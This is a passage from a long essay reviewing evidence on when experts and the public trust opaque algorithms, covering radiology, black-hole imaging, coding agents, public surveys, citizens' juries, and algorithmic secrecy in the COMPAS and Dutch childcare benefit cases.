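Some physicians also wanted to know which variables had driven a prediction, especially if it contradicted their own judgment. One physician said that how the program derived its estimates mattered less than whether it worked, but also that it would be hard to overrule a clinical gut feeling without seeing why the computer rated the patient as higher risk. These statements are compatible because a reason matters much more to someone deciding whether to change their mind than to someone who already agrees with the output.

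These opinions were about imagined or unfinished tools, and practice may differ. Still, the radiologists also reacted most strongly to the lack of reasons when a tool contradicted them.

### Black holes and agreement between methods

Astronomers who make images of black holes cannot check them against the real thing. The Event Horizon Telescope combines radio telescopes around the world into a virtual telescope about as wide as the Earth. Its data have large gaps, so many different images would fit them. An algorithm has to fill the gaps using assumptions, such as that the image is fairly smooth.

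Doboszewski and Elder (2026), in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, describe how the Event Horizon Telescope's scientists ran several imaging algorithms with many different settings and trusted the features that kept appearing. In images of the black hole in the galaxy M87, the ring of light kept appearing, but the bright spots on it moved depending on the method, so the scientists treated the spots as artefacts.

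The algorithms did not use machine learning, and their makers knew what assumptions they contained. Doboszewski and Elder argue that the same strategy could justify trust in opaque methods. They set four conditions:

1. The training data are varied enough to cover the realistic possibilities.
2. Researchers keep track of any bias that their choices introduce.
3. They first test the method where they already know the answer by other means.
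4. The results agree with those of independent methods.

They rely on the third condition for familiar cases and on the fourth when a method goes beyond them. The two philosophers see little need to make opaque methods explainable if scientists use them only where such checks are available.

A cosmology experiment shows why it matters which cases a system was tested on. Researchers trained a network on galaxies simulated by one program, and it could estimate the density of matter in a simulated universe to within about 10% from a single galaxy. But it failed on galaxies simulated by a different program. Anyone who had tested it only on the first program's galaxies would have had excellent evidence that it was reliable, but would have been wrong about where that evidence applied.

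The fourth condition depends heavily on the methods being independent. If three methods each have a 10% chance of producing a false ring and their errors are unrelated, all three will produce one 0.1% of the time. If a shared assumption causes the false ring, they may all produce it 10% of the time. PRIMO, a machine learning method that has made a sharper picture of the M87 black hole, learned from about 30,000 simulated images. A second method trained on the same simulations could agree closely with PRIMO even if the simulations were wrong. This is a concern for the black hole at the centre of our galaxy, because every simulation of it failed at least one of 11 observational checks and scientists cannot tell which assumptions caused the failures.

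The telescope's scientists had not yet used machine learning in their official images, so that part of the argument is a proposal. Astronomers have used an opaque classifier to find asteroid trails in Hubble Space Telescope images. They trained it on 1,488 trails that volunteers had found, and it flagged 2,487 possible new ones. The astronomers confirmed 1,701 of these, or about 68%. A classifier can still be very useful when about a third of its finds are wrong if experts review every one, but their review cannot show how many trails the classifier missed.

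Astronomers can be this careful because they have time and their mistakes do little harm. They published the first image two years after collecting the data, and an error in it would hardly have hurt anyone. A breast radiologist, by contrast, has three minutes and no second algorithm to run.

### Programmers and clinicians with newer systems

Programmers now work with AI agents, language models that write, change and test code in many steps with little supervision. The models are opaque, but people who can read code can inspect what they write. For *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*, Huang, Reyna and colleagues (2025) watched 13 experienced developers use agents and surveyed 99 others. Nine of the 13 worked on tasks in their own field and reviewed every change the agent made. They read the changed lines, ran tests and tried out the program.

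Three others were working outside their field. They let the agent lead and did not necessarily read its code, but they watched its decisions and checked whether the program worked as it should. One used a debugger to fix code that didn't. The developers with less relevant knowledge therefore relied on a weaker check, because a program can work well in a quick trial and still contain a fault that can only be found by reading the code.

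The developers in the survey said they had to change the agent's code about half the time. Huang and colleagues recruited them through AI projects on the code-sharing site GitHub, so these developers were probably more enthusiastic about agents than most programmers.

Agents have since taken on much more of the work. Ververs, Dadkhah and Prechelt (2026), in *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent*, report that developers in 2026 still hold themselves accountable for the result, and that an improvement in the models' reliability in late 2025 made agents easier to adopt. The models had not become easier to inspect, so this is some evidence that experts' reliance can grow with performance alone.

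Clinicians who test newer systems also check them against other evidence. In *Exploring Customizable Interactive Tools for Therapeutic Homework Support in Mental Health Counseling* (2026), therapists compared an AI's summaries with their clients' raw data. *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026) reports a test with 16 kidney specialists and obstetricians, whose average trust in the system was 5.18 out of 7. Senior clinicians checked significantly more than junior ones, yet rated their trust slightly higher, at 5.37 against 4.94. With so few participants, the difference in trust may be due to chance, but it suggests that clinicians who check a system don't necessarily distrust it.

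### What this means for Kim's claim

The chest radiologists regularly changed their diagnoses because of a tool that gave them no reasons, and one of them called the tool "mission-critical". They are a clear counterexample to Kim's claim that systems must be transparent to earn experts' trust.

The other two departments give her some support. Their radiologists complained that the tools gave no reasons and mostly ignored them. But they also had less time or less evidence to examine, so an explanation might not have changed their behaviour. All three departments better fit the weaker claim that experts need some way to investigate when a system disagrees with them, and an explanation is one such way.

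*Critical Engagement* (2025) argues that designers should let doctors understand how a model reaches its recommendations, so that they can engage with it critically and improve their own practice. The chest radiologists engaged critically without this, because they had a detailed scan to examine. The argument is stronger for bone age, where the radiologists had nothing else to look at. The software could have produced a heatmap for each estimate, but the hospital had not installed that feature. A heatmap might have settled the question about the wrist bones, but it might not have improved the estimates, since heatmaps gave the clinicians in Jabbour's trial no clear protection against biased predictions.

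Experts who cannot inspect a system compare its output with their own judgement, test it on cases they know, ask where its data came from and listen to colleagues they respect. Each of these checks can fail. A tool trained on experts' labels may share their mistakes, which the comparison would then miss. Known cases may differ from new ones. Good data do not guarantee a good model, and colleagues who recommend a tool may all be relying on the same published figure.

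### If experts lose their skill

The first of these checks also depends on experts staying good at the task. Suppose a tool is right in 90 of 100 yes-or-no cases, an expert working alone is right in 85, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree in about 22 cases, and the tool will be wrong in eight or nine of those. If the expert gets out of practice and is right in only 60 cases, they will disagree in 42, and the tool will be wrong in six of those. In the other four cases where the tool is wrong, she will make the same mistake and not notice. She will also learn, correctly, that she is usually the one who is wrong when they disagree, which gives her a good reason to stop checking.

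None of these studies followed experts for long enough to measure a decline in their skills. But the developers working outside their field checked the agent's code less closely, and the junior clinicians checked less than the senior ones. Experts whose skills had faded might well check less too.

Requiring radiologists to reach their own judgement before they see the tool's output should help, because it keeps them in practice and prevents the tool from influencing their first opinion. It also takes time, which many hospitals hope AI will save. *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* (2025), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, describes an editorial in which Eric Topol and Pranav Rajpurkar instead propose clearly separating the work of AI from the work of radiologists. If that meant leaving some scans entirely to AI, radiologists would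 no longer compare its answers with their own on those scans, and they would get less practice at reading them.

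## Will the public accept accuracy in place of an explanation?

Patients, job applicants and defendants usually can't check an algorithm's output the way a radiologist can compare it with a scan, and someone else decides whether to use the algorithm on them. Their views still matter because regulators have to decide on the public's behalf how much explanation to require. People tell researchers that explanations matter a great deal, but when they have to give up accuracy to get one, they tend to choose accuracy, at least in medicine.

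### What people say they want

*Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger, Luo and colleagues, 2022) reports seven studies with 2,475 people in the United States and Britain. In the first, 170 Americans read about 20 uses of AI and rated how important it was that each system be explainable "even if it performs accurately", from 1 (not at all important) to 5 (extremely important). "Explainable" meant that someone could explain the system's decisions in non-technical terms.

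The median rating was 4. For reviewing parole the median was 5, for reporting political news 3 and for organising pictures 2. The ratings were about the same whether the AI made the decision or only recommended one to a person. That is a little surprising, since a person can reject a recommendation, but the two descriptions differed by only a few words and some participants may not have thought much about the difference.

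Two larger surveys, representative of the American and British populations, gave average ratings of 3.70 and 3.68. People rated explainability about 1.5 points higher for high-stakes uses than for low-stakes ones, and almost 0.6 points higher when the system allocated something scarce, such as a job or medical care. Nearly all the scarce things were also high-stakes, so another study separated the two effects by varying the stakes and scarcity in descriptions of the same five decisions, including who gets a vaccine and who gets a standby seat on a flight. High stakes raised the ratings by 0.85 points and scarcity by 0.49.

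So the public shares Kim's intuition that explanations matter more when more is at stake. But people can rate explanations highly without having to give anything up for them. When 261 people rated the importance of explainability for systems with accuracies from 60% to 90%, they rated it slightly lower for the more accurate systems, and the average never fell below 3.72. These ratings don't show how much accuracy people would give up for an explanation.

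### When people have to choose

In their last two studies, Nussberger and colleagues asked participants to move a slider between a "completely accurate" AI that was "not at all explainable" and a "completely explainable" one that was "not at all accurate". In the table, zero means indifference and negative numbers mean a preference for accuracy.

| | First study (112 people) | Replication (1,344 people) |
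|---|---|---|
| Average preference | −0.36 | −0.32 |
| Change when stakes were high | −0.42 | −0.28 |
| Change when resources were scarce | −0.30 | −0.15 |

High stakes and scarcity made people rate explanations as more important, but also made them more willing to give explanations up for accuracy. These findings are consistent, because a serious illness gives a patient more reason than a mild one to want an explanation, and even more reason to want the right diagnosis.

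The preference for accuracy was modest. The reported test statistics imply that the average answer in both studies was only about a quarter of a standard deviation from indifference. If the answers followed a bell curve, about 40% would have favored explanation, but this is a rough estimate because slider answers often don't follow one. The effects of stakes and scarcity were also extremely small in the replication, where each person saw only one combination of the two and had less reason to think about the contrast.

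The question probably favoured accuracy. A system that is "not at all accurate" is useless however well someone explains it. Nussberger and colleagues also acknowledge that mentioning "mistakes" in their definition of accuracy may have made people value it more. A choice between 90% accuracy without an explanation and 85% with one would have been closer to what a hospital might face.

Kühne, Jacobsen and colleagues (2025) avoided such extremes in a German survey, *Attitudes Toward AI Usage in Patient Health Care*, which described imaginary hospital systems to 3,030 people from the general population. The systems varied in reliability, transparency, cost and how independently they acted. Reliability explained up to 10.5% of the variation in people's attitudes and transparency up to 4%, while cost and independence explained no more than 1.5% each. People wanted the AI to be more reliable than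 current practice, and they strongly disapproved of systems whose results nobody could trace.

These percentages depend partly on how far apart the researchers set the best and worst versions of each attribute, so they don't establish that reliability is two and a half times as important as transparency. Together, the four attributes explained less than a fifth of the variation. On average, attitudes to hospital AI were neutral to slightly negative.

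### Two citizens' juries

*Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) studied people who had five days to think about this question, which survey respondents may never have considered. In February 2019, two citizens' juries met in Manchester and Coventry, each with 18 members chosen to resemble the population of England. The jurors heard and questioned expert witnesses and discussed four scenarios: diagnosing strokes, matching donated kidneys to patients, selecting job applicants, and a criminal justice case in which the risk of reoffending mattered.

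For each scenario, jurors voted for one of three systems. System A was less accurate than a human expert but could explain its decisions fully. System B was as accurate as an expert, and people could know which factors affected its decisions but not how. System C was more accurate than an expert but gave no explanation.

| Votes out of 36 | Stroke | Kidney transplant | Recruitment | Criminal justice |
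|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: least accurate, full explanation | 0 | 1 | 7 | 15 |
| B: expert accuracy, partial explanation | 5 | 2 | 20 | 13 |
| C: most accurate, no explanation | 31 | 33 | 9 | 8 |

Before the juries met, 23 of the 36 jurors said they were not very or not at all comfortable with fully automating more decisions as systems improved, about the same proportion as in an earlier survey of 2,074 adults. The question was general and did not mention medicine, so the jurors' votes don't prove that five days of evidence changed their minds. But their general discomfort with automation was a poor predictor of what they would choose for a stroke patient.

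High stakes cannot explain the votes, because a criminal justice decision can also change someone's life. The jurors' reasons suggest two better explanations.

One consideration is whether the person affected could use the explanation. Jurors thought that an applicant who learned why she was rejected could improve her chances next time, and that an offender who knew which factors counted against him could work on them. They saw less use for the reasons behind a stroke diagnosis, which patients don't normally receive from doctors either. One juror compared a patient matched with a kidney to a lottery winner, who needs to know that she has won but not the order in which the balls came out. A few disagreed, arguing that more information could help patients avoid another stroke.

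The other is whether "accurate" had a clear meaning. Jurors doubted that a job always has one best person for it, and one said that accuracy mattered less in criminal justice because the data were "so subjective anyway". The radiologists had a similar doubt about the labels used to test their tools. Jurors thought an explanation would help people notice when a system was repeating past bias, although some hoped that AI would be less biased than the people it replaced.

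The contrast between health care and the other scenarios may be weaker than it looks in the table. The witnesses in the health scenarios included a patient waiting for a kidney and a support worker from a stroke charity, while those in the others were recruiters and criminal justice experts. A juror who has just listened to someone waiting for a transplant may well vote for the most accurate match. Nobody who had lost a job or a court case because of an algorithm gave evidence. The recruitment vote also differed between the cities. Manchester's jurors split evenly between the three systems, while 14 of Coventry's 18 chose system B.

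Van der Veer and colleagues conclude that the law should not give people a right to an explanation of every automated decision. That follows if requiring an explanation reduces accuracy, but as Rudin argues, it often doesn't when the data are a table of meaningful columns. Van der Veer and colleagues accept that simple models sometimes do as well as complex ones. The jurors were never offered a system that was both the most accurate and fully explained, and presumably almost all of them would have chosen it.

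### Does an accuracy figure change what people do?

Voting for an accurate system is different from following its advice. *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, 2019) tested whether telling people a model's accuracy affects how they behave. In the first experiment, 1,994 people read about real speed dates and predicted whether one person would want to see the other again. They then saw a model's prediction and could change their own. Everyone saw the same predictions, but some people were told nothing about the model's accuracy, while others were told it had been right in 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% of other cases.

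People who read that the model was 90% or 95% accurate switched to its answer more often than people who saw a lower figure or none. After answering questions about 20 dates, everyone saw their own score and the model's, which was always 80%. The stated accuracy explained about 6% of the variation in how often people switched before they saw these scores, and 1.4% over the next 20 dates. Paying some participants ten cents for each correct answer made no detectable difference.

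In a later experiment with 1,042 people, the model was right on 55%, 80% or 100% of the first 20 dates, depending on the participant, and then made the same predictions for everyone. People followed it more if it had done well earlier, whatever accuracy they had been told at the start. So seeing how a model performs partly corrects the impression given by its published accuracy.

Twenty cases are weak evidence of a model's accuracy. A model that is right 80% of the time in the long run will get 14 or fewer out of 20 right about one time in five, and people could easily give up on it after such a run. The stated figures came from tests on 500 speed daters, which are much stronger evidence as long as the new cases resemble the old ones. If they don't, a user's own 20 cases may be her only sign that the stated figure doesn't apply.

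People seem to have judged the model against themselves more than against its advertised accuracy. Only 3.4% of participants in the first experiment did at least as well as the model on the first 20 dates. After they saw the scores, people in every group agreed with the model more often, even those who had expected 95% accuracy and saw 80%. Yin and colleagues suggest asking people to try a task themselves before they use a model, to learn how much help they need. This is good advice for speed dating, but it doesn't help patients whose mammograms are read by a model, because they can't read the images themselves.

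Accuracy figures can also raise trust when they shouldn't. In an experiment on detecting deception, *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (2018) found that people trusted a program more when told it was right 50% of the time than when told nothing, even though 50% is no better than guessing on a yes-or-no question. The extra trust almost disappeared when the researchers also expressed the accuracy as a frequency. But *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy* (He, Buijsman and Gadiraju, 2023) reports that familiar analogies could help people understand a system's accuracy without necessarily improving how they relied on it.

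Accuracy can matter more to people than the quality of explanations. *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019) compared versions of classifiers with accuracies of 97%, 76% and 3%, some with more faithful explanations than others. People trusted every version of a more accurate classifier more than any version of a less accurate one. The gaps in accuracy were very large, though, and people can easily distrust a classifier that is nearly always wrong.

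### Mistakes and jokes

Yin's participants saw the model's total score but not which predictions had been wrong. People may react differently when they watch a system make a mistake. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that people lost confidence in an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even when it made better forecasts than a human. Yin and colleagues also cite a study of a simulated production line in which the system's failures affected trust more than its successes did.

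If people react this strongly to errors, very good systems will lose users. Someone who uses a system that is right 90% of the time has a 65% chance of seeing at least one mistake in ten uses (1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65). They may forgive a doctor who makes twice as many. Dietvorst and colleagues later found that people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts slightly. People learned nothing about how the algorithm worked by adjusting its forecasts, so some of the apparent demand for transparency may be a demand for control.

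Yeomans and colleagues found that people preferred joke recommendations from other people to those from an algorithm, although the algorithm was better at predicting what they would find funny. According to Nussberger and colleagues, people who found the system opaque avoided relying on it even when they knew that it outperformed humans.

This is a problem for the idea that people need explanations mainly when the stakes are high, since little depends on a joke. Perhaps people think of their sense of humour as personal and doubt that statistics could capture it. But the subject can't fully explain the result. In experiments by Logg, Minson and Moore, people gave more weight to predictions about music and romantic matches when they thought the predictions came from an algorithm rather than a human expert. This preference weakened when the alternative was their own judgement.

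People rely on an algorithm somewhat more when its accuracy is published, but seeing it make a mistake or feeling that the subject is too personal can make them rely on it less. There is therefore no general public aversion to algorithms for an accuracy figure to overcome.

### Doctors are opaque too

Patients rarely know how a doctor reaches a diagnosis, but they may think they do. Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge (2021), in *Understanding, Explaining, and Utilizing Medical Artificial Intelligence*, tested this with a method psychologists use to expose an illusion of understanding. People rate how well they understand something, try to explain it, then rate their understanding again. If the rating falls, they had overestimated what they knew.

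The ratings fell more for a doctor's decisions than for an algorithm's. People had believed they understood doctors better, which made them more reluctant to use the algorithm. Short explanations of how the algorithm worked made people more willing to use it. An advertising experiment for an app that checks skin for cancer found a similar effect outside the laboratory.

These results change how we should interpret a preference for explainable systems. A patient who refuses an opaque algorithm but accepts an equally opaque doctor is holding them to different standards of transparency. She may have good reasons to prefer the doctor, who can answer questions and is accountable for mistakes. But if she prefers the doctor because she thinks she knows how doctors think, she is probably mistaken.

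The short explanations made people more willing to use the algorithm but did not make it more accurate. If the algorithm was better than the available doctors, the explanations helped patients, but a company with a bad algorithm could write equally convincing ones.

### Depending on people who know

Even a patient with no illusions about doctors can't test a diagnostic program herself. The philosopher John Hardwig argued in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) that anyone who lives among specialists is normally in this position. He defended the principle that if one person has good reasons to believe that another has good reasons to believe a claim, then the first person has good reasons to believe it too. The first person doesn't need to have the evidence, or even be able to understand it.

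Hardwig's best example is a particle physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have carried out the whole experiment or vouched personally for every part of it. Someone who refused to believe anything without checking it would have to reject the paper's result, along with most of modern science. Hardwig concluded that deferring to experts is often more rational than thinking for oneself.

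A woman who accepts a risk score from Allix5, the mammogram program, relies on her doctor, who relies on the FDA, which relies on the maker's tests. Nobody in this chain has to know why the program gave her 4% rather than 2%, but somebody must have good evidence that its scores are accurate. If her doctor wrongly assumes that the FDA checked something, she has no good reason to believe the score, and she won't be able to tell.

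Hardwig's argument leaves open which experts to believe. In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), Alvin Goldman asked how a novice could choose between two experts who disagree. He described five kinds of evidence the novice might use, and each has a counterpart for algorithms.

A novice can listen to the experts' arguments. She often can't judge whether the premises are true, but she may notice that one expert answers every objection while the other avoids them. Goldman warned that this may only reflect skill in debate. His warning applies even more to an algorithm's explanation of itself. A language model can produce a fluent reply to almost any objection, and in the experiment by Bansal and colleagues, people who read a plausible written argument for an AI's answer were more likely to accept its errors.

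She can ask whether other experts agree. Goldman pointed out that numbers alone mean little, since a guru with a thousand followers who repeat whatever he says is still only one source. He made the point with probabilities. When a second expert agrees with the first, the novice should multiply the odds that they are right by

P(second agrees | first is right) / P(second agrees | first is wrong).

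Suppose two programs answer a yes-or-no question, each is right 80% of the time, and their errors are unrelated. The second agrees with the first 80% of the time when the first is right and 20% of the time when it is wrong, so agreement multiplies the odds that the first is right by four. If the second program is a copy of the first, it always agrees, so its agreement leaves those odds unchanged. People seldom know whether two apps run on the same underlying model, so they can't tell how much evidence the apps' agreement provides.

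She can look for the judgement of people who assess experts. For a doctor, this means degrees and licences, and for a program, a regulator's authorisation or an independent audit. This is probably the most practical evidence for most patients, but they need to know what the assessor examined. The FDA's authorisation of Allix5, for example, covers estimates of future risk but not the detection of an existing cancer.

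A novice can look at an expert's track record. Goldman thought this might be the best evidence available to her, because she can sometimes check a prediction that she could never have made. Anyone can see whether an eclipse happens on the day an astronomer named. An algorithm's track record is easier to test than a doctor's, since researchers can run a program on thousands of old cases but could hardly ask a doctor to diagnose them again.

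An individual patient sees far less of that record. Suppose the program puts a woman's five-year risk at 4%, and she is still healthy five years later. The chance of this was 96% if that estimate was right and 99% if her true risk was only 1%, so she learns almost nothing about the program from staying healthy. She has to take the track record on trust too, relying on whoever collected the results for thousands of women.

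Finally, she can consider the expert's interests and biases. A program has no interests of its own, but the company that sells it does, and so does the hospital that hopes to save money with it.

### Who built it

People do seem to use evidence about interests. Cech and Wagner worked with local residents to design the Vienna carbon-footprint tool (*eRollin' On Green*, 2019). Participants trusted it largely because they believed its makers were researchers, not a company seeking profit. Atf and Lewis add that participants gave little weight to whether the tool was accountable.

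Kennedy, Waggoner and Ward report a similar result where the stakes are much higher, in a working paper that Yin and colleagues summarise. People chose between pairs of imaginary models for predicting whether offenders would reoffend. They paid most attention to the amount of training data, the source of the algorithm and its stated accuracy, and considered its transparency less often.

This is hard to reconcile with the juries, in which 28 of 36 people chose some explanation over the highest accuracy in criminal justice. Deliberation may explain some of the difference. The jurors had days to think about what an explanation could do for an offender, whereas someone comparing two lists of features may choose whatever looks most like quality. The people in the Kennedy study also seldom considered whether the training data were relevant, whereas the physicians interviewed about heart pumps asked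 about this right after accuracy. A model trained on a million records from the wrong population may be worse than one trained on a few thousand relevant records.

Judging a tool by its maker is reasonable when a profit motive would lead to misleading results. A car company has an obvious reason to understate emissions, and a university research group has less reason to. But good motives don't prevent mistakes. If the Vienna researchers had used the wrong emissions figure for electric cars, participants who trusted the tool because of who built it would have trusted it just as much.

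## When does an owner's secrecy undermine trust?

A maker's motives matter more when the maker also decides what outsiders may learn. Even the makers of a complex system may not understand it, but the owner of a secret formula knows how it works and chooses not to tell the people it affects, whose interests may conflict with the owner's. For example, a defendant might object to a rule if he could read it, and the company that sells the rule would prefer that he not object. Secrecy alone is weak evidence that a system is bad, because companies also hide good formulas from competitors, and a tax office hides how it selects returns for checking so that cheats can't avoid selection. Distrust is more justified when nobody independent of the owner has examined the system.

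### A secret score in a Wisconsin court

COMPAS, made by Northpointe (now Equivant), is a program that American courts and prisons use to estimate whether a person will commit another crime. It computes scores from 1 to 10 using 137 questions about a defendant's record and life. *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2018) reports that one question asks how hard the person finds it to get a job above the minimum wage. Northpointe's documentation describes the score as a weighted sum, but prints the letter *w* in place of each weight. COMPAS isn't a neural network, so a person could probably follow the calculation if the company published it.

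The Supreme Court of Wisconsin's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016) describes how a judge used risk scores in sentencing. Prosecutors said Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. A report prepared for sentencing put him at high risk on all three COMPAS scales. It also warned that the scores were not meant to determine a sentence's severity or whether to imprison someone. The judge nevertheless cited the risk assessment, along with the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's history, when ruling out probation. Loomis was sentenced to six years in prison and five more under supervision.

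Loomis argued that he could not challenge the accuracy of a score when its calculation was a trade secret. The court disagreed because he had seen the scores and a list of 21 questions and answers about his record, such as his 12 previous arrests, and could have disputed any of the answers. That would let a defendant correct a miscount of his arrests, but not challenge a formula he thought gave them too much weight. Without knowing the weights, he also can't tell which answers are worth disputing.

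The court did restrict how judges may use COMPAS. A score must not be the deciding factor, and every report that contains one must warn the judge of four things:

- The company keeps secret how it weighs the factors.
- Nobody has yet validated COMPAS on Wisconsin's population.
- Some studies have asked whether it disproportionately rates minority offenders as high-risk.
- Such tools need constant monitoring as populations change.

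The second warning is the most troubling because it means the judge had neither the formula nor a local test of its accuracy. New York had tested COMPAS and found it satisfactory, but offenders in Wisconsin may differ. The warnings also give a judge reason to be careful with a score but no indication of how much to discount it.

Justice Shirley Abrahamson agreed with the outcome but called the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS "a significant problem". The justices had repeatedly asked the lawyers on both sides how COMPAS worked and got few answers, and the court had turned down Northpointe's request to file a brief. The trial judge said the sentence would have been the same without the scores. If so, the secrecy did not harm Loomis, but a defendant whose sentence did depend on the score would be no better able to challenge it. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2017,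 as SCOTUSblog's *Loomis v. Wisconsin* records.

### What outsiders found without the formula

Two months before the Wisconsin ruling, the news organisation ProPublica published an analysis of COMPAS in Broward County, Florida. ProPublica had obtained the scores through a public records request and matched them with later arrests. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* gives these results for defendants with two years of records.

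| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Rated medium or high risk, among those who did not reoffend | 45% | 23% |
| Rated low risk, among those who reoffended | 28% | 48% |
| Reoffended, among those rated medium or high risk | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded from the first two rows that the program was biased against black defendants. Northpointe replied that a fair score should mean about the same thing whatever a person's race, which is roughly what the third row shows.

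Both sides could be right about the numbers. Suppose a tool flags 60% of the future reoffenders in each of two groups, and 60% of the people it flags in each group go on to reoffend. In a group of 100 with 50 reoffenders, it flags 50 people, 20 of them wrongly, so it wrongly flags 40% of those who don't reoffend. In a group of 100 with 30 reoffenders, it flags 30 people, 12 of them wrongly, so it wrongly flags only 17% of those who don't reoffend. When reoffending rates differ, an imperfect tool generally can't satisfy both ideas of fairness, and publishing the formula would not have settled which idea is right.

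Secrecy was a bigger obstacle to answering another question, whether COMPAS penalises black defendants who are otherwise similar to white ones. ProPublica estimated that black defendants were 45% more likely to get a higher score after allowing for age, record and other factors. Rudin and her co-authors replied that this analysis had mishandled age. They plotted the lowest score at each age, which should fall along a straight line if the company's description of its formula was accurate. Instead, it fell by about 0.056 per year up to age 33, but only 0.021 per year after 50. After subtracting this effect, they found that the scores did not necessarily depend on race.

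They could not confirm their reconstruction because they had none of the answers about work, education or drug use. They also found people with long criminal records and low scores, but could not tell whether those scores were mistakes. Two groups of capable outsiders therefore disagreed about something the company could have settled from its own records.

By contrast, ProPublica released its data, which allowed Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, to find a processing error that had raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The error makes the figures in the third row of the table too high but hardly changes those in the first two. *In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning* (2020) states that ProPublica's findings "were not validated", which seems too sweeping because the difference in error rates remained after the correction.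 The dispute is over what that difference means.

### Did secrecy buy accuracy?

The usual defence of trade secrets is that companies will not invest in good products if competitors can copy them. In *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, Dressel and Farid (2018) tested the accuracy of COMPAS, proprietary software that courts use to predict reoffending. They asked people with little or no expertise in criminal justice to predict from short descriptions whether defendants would reoffend. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Court Software No Better Than Mechanical Turk at Predicting Repeat Crime*, these people were right in 67% of cases and COMPAS in 65.2%. A formula that used only age and the number of previous convictions did about as well.

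The finding that people predict reoffending about as well as COMPAS does not hold on all data. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* repeated the test and got similar figures, 64% for people and 65% for COMPAS, but algorithms beat people on three other datasets. The evidence that simple formulas can match COMPAS is stronger, since a basic statistical model reached 68% in the repeat. None of these figures is much better than the accuracy of predicting that nobody will reoffend. That prediction would be right about 64% of the time on Barenstein's corrected reoffending rate, although it would not help a judge tell one defendant from another.

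Rudin's case for interpretable models suggests that a court could get much the same accuracy from a formula that a defendant can read. Where that is true, the owner's commercial interest is a poor reason to keep the defendant from knowing how the algorithm works.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Public bodies also keep algorithms secret, sometimes with worse results. From 2013, the Dutch tax authority used a model trained on past cases to flag childcare benefit applications that might contain errors or fraud. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that the model treated not having Dutch nationality as a sign of risk. An official reviewed the applications with the highest scores, but the model gave no reasons for the scores. Parents who asked what they had done wrong often got no useful answer.

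The authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters and demanded money back, often tens of thousands of euros. Some families lost their homes. The Dutch government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

Opacity made this injustice harder to discover. Parents could not know that nationality had counted against them, and officials could not see why they were looking at a particular file. But the harshest part of the policy had nothing to do with the model. Officials made parents repay a whole year's benefit because of a missing document or a small unpaid contribution, and the country's highest administrative court accepted this reading of the law until 2019. Officials also investigated whole childcare agencies and treated all their customers as suspects, which did not require an algorithm. With a perfect explanation of her score, a mother would have known why an official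 had opened her file, but she would still have owed the same debt.

### Access to the code or reasons for the decision

Citizens seem to respond more to an explanation of a decision than to publication of the algorithm behind it. *Explaining Why the Computer Says No* (Grimmelikhuijsen, 2023) compared the two in imagined cases of a refused visa and suspected welfare fraud. Explaining the decision affected trust more than making the algorithm accessible did, and some of the effect extended to trust in the official involved, but the results differed between the two cases. *A Replication of Explaining Why the Computer Says No* (Fang, Zhou and Chen, 2025) found that explanations also raised trust in China, and that access mattered there too. *Is Algorithmic Accessibility Sufficient?* (Li and Sun, 2025) reports that accountability affected trust more strongly than access did.

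These experiments measured how trustworthy a system seemed to participants, who could not check whether it was actually trustworthy. *Explanations Increase Citizen Trust in Police Algorithmic Recommender Systems* tested a mock version of a Dutch police system on 717 people and found that any explanation increased trust and made people more likely to follow the recommendation.

### Trustworthiness instead of trust

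In her 2002 BBC Reith Lectures, *A Question of Trust*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill argued that more trust is a poor aim for institutions, because trusting the untrustworthy does harm. In her view, people should aim to trust only those who deserve it. To do so, they need evidence of competence, honesty and reliability that they can assess for themselves.

Disclosure doesn't guarantee such evidence. O'Neill pointed out that openness removes secrecy, but deception damages trust more than secrecy does. An institution can publish a great deal and still mislead, and people who know that everything they write will become public may write less honestly. Northpointe's formula, for example, gives each weight only as *w*, so nobody outside the company can use it to judge the score.

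Her argument shows that disclosure is not enough, though it can still be necessary. A defendant can assess a short statement that independent statisticians tested the program on people like him and found it right two times in three. But the statisticians could write that statement only if someone disclosed the scores and records to them.

The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen goes further in *Transparency is Surveillance* (2022), arguing that demands for public reasons can damage expert work even when everyone is honest. Experts often act on reasons that only people with their training can appreciate. If they must justify themselves to outsiders, they can invent reasons that outsiders will accept, which is the deception O'Neill feared, or they can limit themselves to actions they can justify publicly and so stop using part of their expertise. A social worker might sense from long experience that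 a child is in danger, but act only on the items of a checklist because newspaper readers would understand those. Transparency also exposes bias and corruption, and Nguyen doesn't conclude that we should give it up, only that these benefits come with some loss of skill.

This is a real problem for judges and doctors, but it is a weak defence of COMPAS. The program's weights are already written down as numbers, so publishing them wouldn't require anyone to put a trained sensibility into words, and the scores would be the same if everyone could read them. Nguyen's argument could also count against secret scores, because a judge under pressure to give public reasons may rely on a number that sounds objective. The argument also allows for experts to answer to other experts, who can appreciate reasons that the public can't.

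### What an auditor needs to see

An auditor can inspect a system and report on it without publishing how it works. An audit can therefore give outsiders evidence while protecting a legitimate secret, but what the auditor can find depends on her access.

| Access | What the auditor can do | What she may miss |
|---|---|---|
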